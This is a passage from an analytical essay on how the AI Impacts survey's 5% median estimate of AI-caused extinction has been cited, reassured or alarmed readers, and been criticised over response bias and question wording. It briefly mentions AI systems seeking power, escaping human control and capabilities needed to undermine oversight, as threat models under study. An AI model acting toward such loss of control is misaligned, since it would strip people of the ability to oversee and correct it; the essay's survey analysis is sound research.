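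The more basic objection is that nobody has records of AI catastrophes to count, or an agreed model of how one would happen. HSE, by contrast, can compare its limits with recorded deaths. In 1999/2000, for example, 1 in 21,438 construction workers in Britain died at work. HSE drew its 50-death criterion from studies of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and engineers can work towards that limit by testing parts and modelling how they fail.

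In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed risk limits from several industries and concluded that AI companies should adopt similar ones, but that current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle a decision. They recommend that companies let a risk limit inform their choices and rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do, which are easier to test.

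HSE also calls its own limits guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. It says they "rarely bite", because hazards large enough to reach them usually cause public concern that plays a bigger part in the decision. When nobody can confidently estimate how likely a hazard is, HSE works from credible scenarios instead of measured frequencies. It takes precautions if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote.

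Under HSE's procedure, a hazard can't be ignored just because the numbers for it are poor, but this gives the 5% estimate little support. HSE says that a good reason for precaution could be a hazard's similarity to others known to be dangerous, or a sound theoretical account of how the harm would come about, peer reviewed if necessary. A poll of researchers is neither. The case for precaution would depend on the arguments that persuaded some researchers to give high estimates, and very little on the median.

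### The aeroplane and the slogan

Most people who heard about the survey in 2023 heard about it through a comparison with a plane. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, asked audiences to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash and kill everyone. Lester Holt replied "Leave me at the gate!" when Raskin used the comparison in a television interview, transcribed in *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*.

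The claim about extinction risk changed from one telling to the next. In the presentation that BroBible reported, Harris said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI". That matches the loss-of-control version of the extinction question, whose median was 10%. The New York Times essay by Harari and colleagues attributed the danger to "future A.I. systems", which sounds like the general version, whose median was 5%. Holt told his viewers that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That matches a third question, on which 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance.

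Sundin traced the slogan to its source in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, written for the optimistic news site Warp News. In 2022, 162 people answered the loss-of-control version of the question, and 81 of them gave 10% or more, which matches Harris's figure of half. But the Times essay had attributed the result to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Roughly that many people took the survey overall, and AI Impacts had chosen them because they had published at conferences, not because they worked at leading companies.

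Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also fact-checked the slogan that spring and found the survey unconvincing. Sundin thought a sample this small and unrepresentative shouldn't be central to anyone's case. He gave the question a response rate of 4%, which is unfair because most of the people he counted as not answering had never seen it. His complaint about selection is better, since two versions of the question were available and the campaigners used the one with the higher median.

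The choice made little difference to the slogan. Holt's version was based on 559 answers and needed only "nearly" before "half" to be accurate. By 2023, "half" was the top of the range across the four questions. Narrowing the outcome to extinction was a bigger distortion, both in the slogan and in later headlines.

The comparison has problems even with the right percentage. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called it "wildly misleading" the day after the Times essay appeared, pointing out that flight safety rests on well-understood physics, mechanics and data, while he considered the AI estimates "just made-up numbers" (Giansiracusa, 2023). The same objection applies to comparing AI with regulated risks, but it is stronger here because aviation is among the most thoroughly measured dangerous activities. An aircraft engineer who said 10% would presumably have found something wrong with the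 plane, and the listener reacts to that imagined evidence as much as to the number.

Sundin replied that there is no aeroplane, because nobody knew how to build the superintelligent system that might take control, or even had a blueprint for it. He compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. This was a fair description of the researchers' position and a good reason to expect their estimates to be poor, but it is not much of a reason to be calm. If the plane doesn't exist yet, people still have time to decide whether and how to build it, and the Times essay recommended slowing down for that reason.

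Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps" over the previous year in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

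The new version uses Hubinger's estimate instead of the survey, which is an improvement in one respect, because he works at a company that builds the systems in question and few of the survey's respondents did. His estimate is also far more alarming than theirs. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year, roughly twenty times the rate implied by 5% over a century. But it is one person's number, and Giansiracusa's objection applies to it as much as to the median. It may also mean something different from an aircraft engineer's 10%, since Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

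### In policy arguments

Campaigners who cite the survey in policy debates often quote the share of worried researchers instead of the median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with no official standing, notes that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. It uses this figure, alongside the personal estimates of Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, to argue that governments and companies must jointly halt the race to superintelligence.

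The treaty proposal's figure is accurate and includes the condition that machines can outperform people at every task. It shows that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk, but it isn't enough to justify a halt, since the same researchers were divided on whether slower progress would be better. The case for a treaty needs another argument, such as the proposal's argument that no company can safely stop alone.

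The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens its page of expert opinion, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, with the 2022 result for the same question, 48%. It attributes this result to 738 conference attendees, but only 559 people answered the question, and AI Impacts had invited paper authors, not attendees. A reader who sees only the website will think researchers are noticeably more worried than the later and much larger survey found.

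Other claims go well beyond the survey's results. A speaker quoted in PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* says that if companies build a superintelligence, "most experts" put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50%. That range can't be the ESPAI median, which has never been above 10%. The article then gives the probability of a nuclear meltdown as about one in ten million, without saying whether that is per year, per reactor or over a plant's lifetime. Neither number comes with a time period, so a reader can't tell how much larger one risk is than the other.

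A House of Lords Library briefing for members of the UK's upper house discusses the likelihood of losing control of AI in terms of what systems can already do. It reports that experts agree current systems can't undermine human control, then cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in December 2025 that some of the capabilities needed to do so were improving. This evidence doesn't give a probability of extinction, but researchers can check it by testing the next model.

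## Why others read five percent as reassuring

People who find the five-percent estimate reassuring focus on the other 95%. In 2023, half of the respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence at 5% or less, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. People who work full-time on catastrophic risk tend to give much higher estimates. Someone who trusts the survey could conclude that AI researchers mostly expect things to go well, and that the frightening numbers come from a small group who were already worried.

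A few news sites read the five-percent figure as reassuring in January 2024, but hardly any researchers have done so under their own names. This reading is partly right, since most respondents think catastrophe is unlikely. But the survey doesn't show that they find the risk acceptable, and most of them are concerned about AI, though often about things other than extinction.

### The case for calm

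On average, respondents in 2023 gave good or extremely good outcomes a 52% chance and bad or extremely bad ones 27%. Grace put the 2022 figure for the two bad categories at 31%, so researchers became slightly less gloomy in the year ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation.

Some of the survey's less well-known answers support the reassuring reading more than the 5% does. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues report that 11% said "almost entirely" and 44% said "to a large extent", while 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". So a majority attributed much of the concern to misunderstanding. The question didn't mention extinction or specify whose concerns to consider, and some respondents may have been thinking of fears about robots in films.

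AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median estimate below 50 percent. Power-seeking is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction, so an optimist can say that researchers doubt one of the steps toward catastrophe as well as catastrophe itself. The doubt is mild, though, because respondents disagreed about this trait as they did about the others.

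Two other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite also support a reassuring reading. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. In 2022, 64% of 327 computational linguists disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The 2022 result is stronger evidence for calm than a median of 5%, because most respondents rejected the idea that such a disaster was even plausible, although more than a third accepted it.

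Five percent can also look low beside specialists' estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among machine-learning researchers.

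The two groups answered different questions more than two years apart, and the summit's question covered every cause of extinction, not only AI. The organizers also warned that their respondents had probably already decided these risks deserved attention. This selection is the main reason to discount the 25%, but the gap could also exist because studying the subject makes people more worried.

The ESPAI data show a smaller gap of the same kind. On the extinction question, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little or very little. According to AI Impacts, "a little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, and "a lot" meant that respondents had thought about it enough to have their own views. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell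 whether thinking about the subject makes people more concerned or whether people who are already concerned think about it more. If thinking about it raises concern, the general researcher's 5% is the less informed estimate, and the lower figure is not very reassuring.

### Who has argued this way

DailyAI came close to the reassuring reading when it called the results mixed but concluded that "AI risks are not deemed to have reached a critical mass yet". AI Impacts hadn't asked about a critical mass, and it's unclear what answer would have shown one. The article then discussed deepfakes, election interference and the possibility that large technology companies exaggerate the dangers to win favourable regulation. Its better argument is that extinction through AI is highly speculative, with little evidence that it could happen soon. That may be right, but that judgement doesn't depend on the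 survey. Decrypt was also unworried, but it had mistaken a 5% probability for 5% of researchers.

Named researchers who take comfort from the 5% are hard to find. Those who consider extinction fears overblown have mostly criticized the survey instead, as several did in Scientific American. Émile Torres saw no need to panic, according to OODA Loop, but only because such surveys have a poor record. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended Sundin's May 2023 article against the "half of researchers" slogan, which also objected to the sample, as "worth reading". Ananya Karanam of University College London argues that researchers aren't concerned about extinction in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, but her evidence is a different survey, in which 3% named extinction as their greatest worry.

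The argument that five percent is reassuring comes mainly from journalists. This is probably because drawing comfort from the median requires some trust in it, and the researchers least worried about extinction tend to think the respondents were guessing. Journalists had to say something about the number whether they trusted it or not.

The closest precedent involves a different survey. In September 2016, before the first ESPAI results came out, Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years,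 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the later dates to mean that the fellows saw no threat. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who spoke publicly about his worries over superintelligence, was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years." He and Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat to humanity. They pointed out that the same answers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, and that his logic would also justify ignoring climate change.

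Russell and Dafoe, one of Grace's co-authors on the first ESPAI paper, cited a different survey, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had questioned the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting a personal attack on Bostrom but didn't withdraw his conclusion.

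Etzioni had inferred a lack of concern from a date. Inferring it from a probability is more reasonable, since a low enough probability would be a reason not to worry. But ESPAI, unlike Etzioni's survey, also asked about concern, so nobody needs to infer it.

### Optimists who see a serious risk

The figure of 68% sounds more comforting than it should because a respondent counts as a "net optimist" just by giving more probability to the two good outcomes together than to the two bad ones. Suppose a researcher answers 40% for extremely good, 15% for good, 5% for bad and 40% for extremely bad. That adds up to 55% for good outcomes and 45% for bad ones, so the researcher is a net optimist despite seeing a 40% chance of something like extinction.

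Few real answers were that extreme, but 48% of the net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. The 68% therefore indicates which way researchers lean, but little about how confident they are.

### Unlikely, acceptable, or no concern

The reassuring reading tends to merge three claims, namely that catastrophe is unlikely, that the risk is acceptable and that researchers are not concerned.

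Most respondents think catastrophe is unlikely, in the sense of less likely than not. In 2022, 9% of them gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 50% or more, and in 2023 only about one in ten put the chance at 25% or more. Grace drew attention to the 9% because it had been 3% in 2016, though the median hadn't changed. A headline saying that most AI researchers don't expect AI to cause extinction would still be accurate.

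AI Impacts never asked whether the risk is acceptable. The nearest question was which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They could choose among five:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

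About two-thirds of respondents chose the current speed or something faster, which is decent evidence that most researchers in 2023 didn't think the danger called for a slowdown. The question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they weren't just hoping that their own country or laboratory would win a race. But someone might want faster progress for the sake of new medicines and still think that developers are taking too few precautions.

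The answers about safety research suggest that many respondents held a view like this. In 2023, 70% said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it currently does, up from 49% in 2016. People who were satisfied with how the field handles risk would have had less reason to want this. If anything, the combination resembles what regulators call a tolerable risk, which people may run as long as they keep working to reduce it.

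The 70% doesn't measure worry about extinction in particular. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Its examples included both making algorithms easier to interpret and studying long-term existential risks, so a researcher who cares only about reliable software could have asked for more safety research.

Specialists' priorities don't closely follow their estimates either. The summit attendees, whose median estimate was 25%, leaned very slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on the danger of AI systems seizing power, while 73% wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. The organizers had asked about changes to current spending, and some attendees may have thought that enough was already being spent on the danger from AI systems themselves.

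The claim that researchers are not concerned is wrong as it stands. AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these five:

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
- the manipulation of large-scale public opinion (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
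- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worsening economic inequality (71%)

Every other scenario on the list also drew that level of concern from more than 30% of respondents.

In its heading for the leading scenarios, DailyAI said that immediate risks eclipse long-term ones. That goes too far, because respondents were considering the next thirty years, which included the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Engineered viruses are also hard to class as an everyday harm, since a bad enough one could kill a large part of humanity.

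But DailyAI was right about the order. The two scenarios closest to the usual story of extinction, in which AI systems have the wrong goals, were both in the lower half of the list. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't show which reason respondents had. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so they could have topped the list because they were likely, even if respondents thought a loss of control would be far worse.

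AI Impacts also asked about that danger more directly, using Russell's argument that a highly capable system may follow its instructions exactly and still produce something nobody wanted. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems. This is roughly what one would expect if they thought the problem was serious but decades away, though they may have since changed their minds about the timing.

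A more careful version of the reassuring claim is that most researchers worry more about other dangers than about extinction. The ESPAI answers are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the list of scenarios didn't include extinction by name.

### Five percent beside twenty-five

IT Brew (2024) opened its report with relief that experts had "only" given 5%. The word implies a comparison with a higher number, but the article didn't name one. Readers in 2026 can find several higher estimates that make the median researcher's 5% seem low. Axios lists 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

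Other comparisons have the opposite effect. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament that included several kinds of expert and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The table compares the tournament's results, as Grace and colleagues report them, with answers to the 100-year version of the ESPAI extinction question and to the summit survey.

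| Group | Median | What they estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | 2% | The same |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | The same |
| 15 general existential-risk experts, 2022 | 4.75% | The same |
| 655 ESPAI respondents, 2023 | 5% | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years |
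| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause |

The ESPAI median is a fifth of the summit's and about thirteen times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap with the superforecasters must come from the wording, since the tournament asked only about extinction. The 15 existential-risk experts gave almost the same number as the ESPAI respondents, though for a narrower outcome. Their median is very uncertain because there were so few of them, but it is a reason to doubt that specialists in general are five times as worried as other researchers.

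A low figure can seem calming beside a higher one because few people have an independent sense of what a 5% chance of extinction amounts to. They have never had to act on one, so they judge it against whatever other number is at hand. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was put, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some other improbable events. The experiment tested the numbers people produce, and their reactions to a number in a headline may be steadier.

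Comparing two risks makes sense when there is a choice between them. If one surgeon loses 25% of patients and another loses 5%, a patient should be relieved to get the second, even though 5% would be alarming for a routine operation. Estimates of AI risk offer no such choice, because they are rival guesses about a single danger.

A reader who trusts the summit attendees and the ESPAI respondents equally might average their medians of 25% and 5%, ignoring the differences between the questions, and get 15%. Someone who had heard only the 25% should therefore be somewhat relieved to learn of the 5%, and to that extent the comparison with specialists is sound. Someone who had heard only the 5% should become more worried on learning of the 25%, even though the contrast makes the 5% look milder. Even the relieved reader would be taking comfort in a figure of 15%, which exceeds Britain's limit for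 risks imposed on the public if more than about one percentage point of it represents people dying.

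## Disputes over who answered and how the questions were framed

Readers who find the 5% figure alarming and those who find it reassuring both assume that it is roughly what AI researchers in general would say. Critics dispute this. Some argue that too few researchers answered, or the wrong ones, and others that the questions steered respondents towards catastrophe. Scientific American gathered several of these complaints in 2024. Katja Grace has replied to most of them, at greatest length in the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025. Her replies are mostly sound, but the exact median is less robust than she suggests.

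### How many people answered the extinction question

The complaint that only a handful of people answered the extinction question is the easiest to settle. Sundin gave a 4% response rate for the loss-of-control version in 2022, apparently by dividing its 162 answers by the roughly 4,271 researchers AI Impacts had contacted. Most of those researchers never saw the question.

AI Impacts showed most questions to a random subset of respondents (between 5% and 50% in 2023), which makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them. Half of the 162 people who answered gave a probability of 10% or more, and chance could have moved that share by about eight percentage points either way. With 661 answers in 2023, the margin was about four points.

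| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered at least one question in the survey | 738 | 2,778 |
| Extinction, general version | 149 | 1,321 |
| Extinction, loss-of-control version | 162 | 661 |
| Extinction, 100-year version | not asked | 655 |
| Answered any version | 311 (42%) | 2,637 (95%) |

Grace's reply that nearly everyone answered some version of the question is true of 2023 but not of 2022. In 2022 only "a subset of participants" received one, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The page gives no count for either version, and Grace accepts that the terse write-up may have caused some of the confusion. The complaint is therefore wrong for 2023 but a fair point about noise for 2022.

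### People who left partway

Few respondents to the 2023 survey quit partway through, as unworried researchers might have done when they saw what it was about. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and 90% of those who saw even the most-skipped question answered it. Grace tests how far the missing people could have moved the median if they were all as unworried as possible.

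Suppose 100 people start the survey, and the five least concerned leave before the extinction question, which comes at the end. The next five least concerned see it and skip it, so 90 people answer. If all 100 had answered, the median would lie between the 50th and 51st least concerned, who are 40th and 41st among the 90. The true median would therefore be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. For the extremely-bad-outcome question, which comes earlier, Grace removes only the first five people, which puts the true median at about the 47.5th percentile. In the real data, the answer at both percentiles was still 5%.

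The median stays at 5% because people like round numbers, and a large block of respondents wrote exactly 5%. The midpoint can move some way down within that block without reaching a different answer. On the extremely-bad-outcome question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, so the block begins at about the 42nd percentile, just below both of Grace's positions.

That leaves a small margin, because the true median for that question would be below 5% if the least concerned 14% had gone missing instead of 5% or 10%. In 2022, 27% of those who started didn't finish. In the same worst case, the true median for that year would be at about the 31st percentile of the recorded answers, and it could have been very low, since a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a 0% chance. It is hardly plausible that everyone who quit was less worried than everyone who stayed, but Grace's check can't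 rule out a lower median for 2022 as it does for 2023.

The check also starts from people who answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues report that another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering any. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, adding them to the 2,704 real answers would lower the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. This is another extreme assumption. These people could see only the first three pages, and extinction is first mentioned on the third, so many probably left before reaching it.

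### The people who never replied

About 15,200 of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses never opened the survey. The dispute over the response rate is about what to assume about the people who didn't answer. Without any assumption, the share of invited researchers who would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance could be anywhere from 8% to 94%.

After Grace shared the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called lilly argued that a 15% response rate made them nearly worthless as evidence of what the field thinks. Lilly suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Two computer science professors had told lilly that their colleagues seemed less concerned than the results implied. Lilly also pointed out that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* asks for a response rate above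 60%.

Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is ordinary. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A later University College London survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. These comparisons are a good defence against a charge of incompetence, but they don't show that the answers are representative, because surveys of busy specialists could all get low response rates and all be biased.

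Another forum user, in the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, took a more useful approach and asked how strongly researchers' opinions would have to affect their willingness to reply. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40% or so of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would represent only about 20% of the field. The user found even a twofold effect implausible, because the invitation had described the survey as being about AI progress. The largest demographic differences in response were about 1.5 to one, and the user expected any effect of opinion to be around that size.

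The same method works for the median. In the table below, "worried" researchers are those who would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

| How likely worried researchers are to reply, relative to others | Share of the field giving at least 5% | Share of the field giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 times | 50% | 33% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 31% |
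| 2 times | 41% | 27% |
| 3 times | 31% | 21% |

A ratio of 1.37 is enough to bring the median to the edge of 5%, and the forum user thought 1.5 was realistic. So nobody can be confident that the median for all machine-learning researchers is 5% rather than, say, 2% or 3%. A threefold effect would be remarkable for an invitation that didn't mention risk. But even that would leave about a fifth of the field giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace's claim that many researchers take the possibility seriously is therefore much better supported than the 5% median usually quoted for it.

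### Whether worried researchers were keener to reply

Grace thinks the real effect was small, partly because the invitation was vague, though it did name some of the researchers and link to earlier rounds. By October 2023 the extinction result had appeared in the New York Times, so some recipients must have guessed what the survey would ask. She doubts there were many, and notes that only four respondents to the 2024 round mentioned her by name in their written comments. It also isn't clear which way recognition would shift the results, since a sceptic who had seen the slogan might reply in order to correct it.

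Grace's best evidence is how much respondents had thought about the subject before. Only 10% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. When Grace leaves out everyone who had thought about it even a moderate amount, the median on the extinction question is still 5%. People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it. This makes it very hard to argue that AI safety campaigners produced the 5% by answering in large numbers, although Grace agrees that they were probably keener than most to take part.

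One table in Grace and colleagues' paper seems to undercut this, but two of its entries have probably been swapped. In the table, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. If that were right, even a modest surplus of interested people would greatly affect the results. However, the same appendix lists a median of 5% for the first group, which is impossible if 71% of its members answered above 10%. The table lists 41% for the same group's answers on extremely good outcomes. If 41% is really the figure for extremely bad outcomes, it fits both the group's median and the overall share of 38%. The gap between the two groups would then be 41% against 34%, too small to distort the results much.

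The evidence on prior thought doesn't cover the opposite case, in which people who know the subject well don't respond because they consider it nonsense. Thomas Dietterich, for example, read the questions and declined. Grace knows of a few others, and mentions a rough estimate that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this is too high. Suppose it were correct, all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. Then 53% of the field would still give at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

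Changing that would take about 16% of non-respondents. Grace's estimate comes from answers people gave through a link in the 2024 invitation, where they could explain why they were declining. Out of tens of thousands, twelve people did so, and two of them gave reasons of this kind. Twelve answers are too few to distinguish 10% from 16%.

Grace suggests paying some recipients much more than $50 to see whether the answers change as more people reply. Lilly had similarly proposed surveying a smaller sample and paying $100 each. Grace answered that she had tried $100 in 2022 and that, if anything, fewer people responded, so the remaining researchers may have reasons other than money for not replying.

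### Missing venues and missing professors

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who fact-checked the slogan), criticized AI Impacts' invitation list, telling Scientific American that it left out the leading AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Researchers there tend to study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and might well have given lower probabilities of extinction.

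To lower the median, AI Impacts would have needed more than 420 additional answers, all below 5%. At a 15% response rate, that would have meant writing to about 2,800 more people. Mitchell's objection is stronger as a criticism of how the respondents are described. The survey covers authors at six technical venues, but a headline about what "AI researchers" or "scientists" think implies a wider group.

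Mitchell ignored her own invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers who ask her for more work. She suspected that others in her position did the same, leaving more junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard" to respond. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who hadn't, and found differences in several groups, including that senior researchers did reply less.

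| Group | How often they replied | How their answers differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median on the extinction question as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average recipient | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, against 58% overall |
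| Researchers from Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average recipient | Median of 10% on the extinction question, against 5% for North America and Europe |

Correcting for these gaps would change the estimate little. Including more industry researchers or highly cited authors would leave it about where it is, and women were only about a tenth of the people invited. Including more researchers from Asia would raise it, contrary to what most critics expect. But the comparison covers only traits that can be looked up, such as age, sex and citation count. Two professors who match on all of these can still disagree completely about AI, and there is no way to tell from public records whether the one who replied was more worried than the one who didn't.

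### Money from effective altruists

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both support effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. According to Scientific American, some researchers suspect these ties influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns, said some people in AI were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because they felt it came at the expense of other issues.

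Grace told the magazine that this criticism was "probably hard to head off". She pointed out that she had written a long piece on the arguments against expecting AI to kill everyone, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assume. In the FAQ she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to flatter anyone. Much of the money also goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then add bias to please funders.

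This is a good answer to an accusation of dishonesty, but the critics in Scientific American were instead concerned that people who already consider extinction an important question had decided to ask about it. That is true, and Grace doesn't deny it. Outsiders can look into whether it affected the numbers, since her team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and the anonymized answers.

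The names on the invitation could also have attracted sympathetic people. In 2022 Grace sent out versions with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI. The response rate before reminders was 8–9% for every combination of logos she tried. She says this wasn't a careful experiment. It also measured only how many people replied, so it would have missed the effect of a logo that attracted worried researchers and put off as many unworried ones.

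### Questions that assume the machine exists

Dietterich mainly objected to the questions. He said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer given under that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

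The assumption that HLMI will exist doesn't explain the 5%. In the wordings AI Impacts published, only one of the four questions about catastrophe, the one about extremely bad outcomes, includes that assumption. The three versions of the extinction question don't, yet their medians were no lower and their means were higher. The assumption could matter in principle, since a researcher who gives HLMI a 40% chance of ever existing, and sees a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does, puts the overall risk from HLMI at 2%.

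Someone could still argue that the earlier questions had made respondents gloomy before they reached the one about extinction. Grace replies that half of them rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. The other half did not, so comparing the two halves would show whether the order mattered.

Dietterich makes a stronger case about how people use the answers. A median of 1% would also have alarmed anyone who multiplied it by the world's population. He would rather fund careful research on each risk and benefit, because he doubts that most respondents are analysing anything when they write down a number.

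Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions invite "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. The objection is partly unfair, since AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence by what it can do and gave one version of the extinction question a time limit. But he is right that the questions hardly describe a mechanism. Even the loss-of-control version names only a general kind of failure, so two people who both answered 5% may have imagined different disasters.

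More detail in the question wouldn't necessarily have produced lower estimates. The loss-of-control version is the most specific about causes, and it got the highest estimates. A question about a single detailed scenario would also leave out every other way things could go wrong. Respondents who found no mechanism plausible could answer 0%.

Van Erven also called such notions a "smokescreen" that distracts from more urgent problems. Grace thinks that concerns about different dangers add up to a general reason for care. The questionnaire covered several of the problems van Erven had in mind, and respondents ranked some of them above the scenarios closest to extinction.

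### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

Grace concedes most to the criticism that the question combines extinction with disempowerment. She wanted to cover any future that amounts to the end of humanity, but as a result nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% is for everyone dying and how much is for, say, a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to control its population. A researcher could consider extinction absurd and still worry a great deal about such a dictatorship.

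Grace added the extinction question in 2022 to find out what people meant by "extremely bad". When the medians were 5% and 10%, she guessed that much of the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes was for disasters on the level of extinction. That was a reasonable guess, but the new question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers couldn't separate the two. In the FAQ, she warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, partly because extinction and disempowerment may bring different causes to mind.

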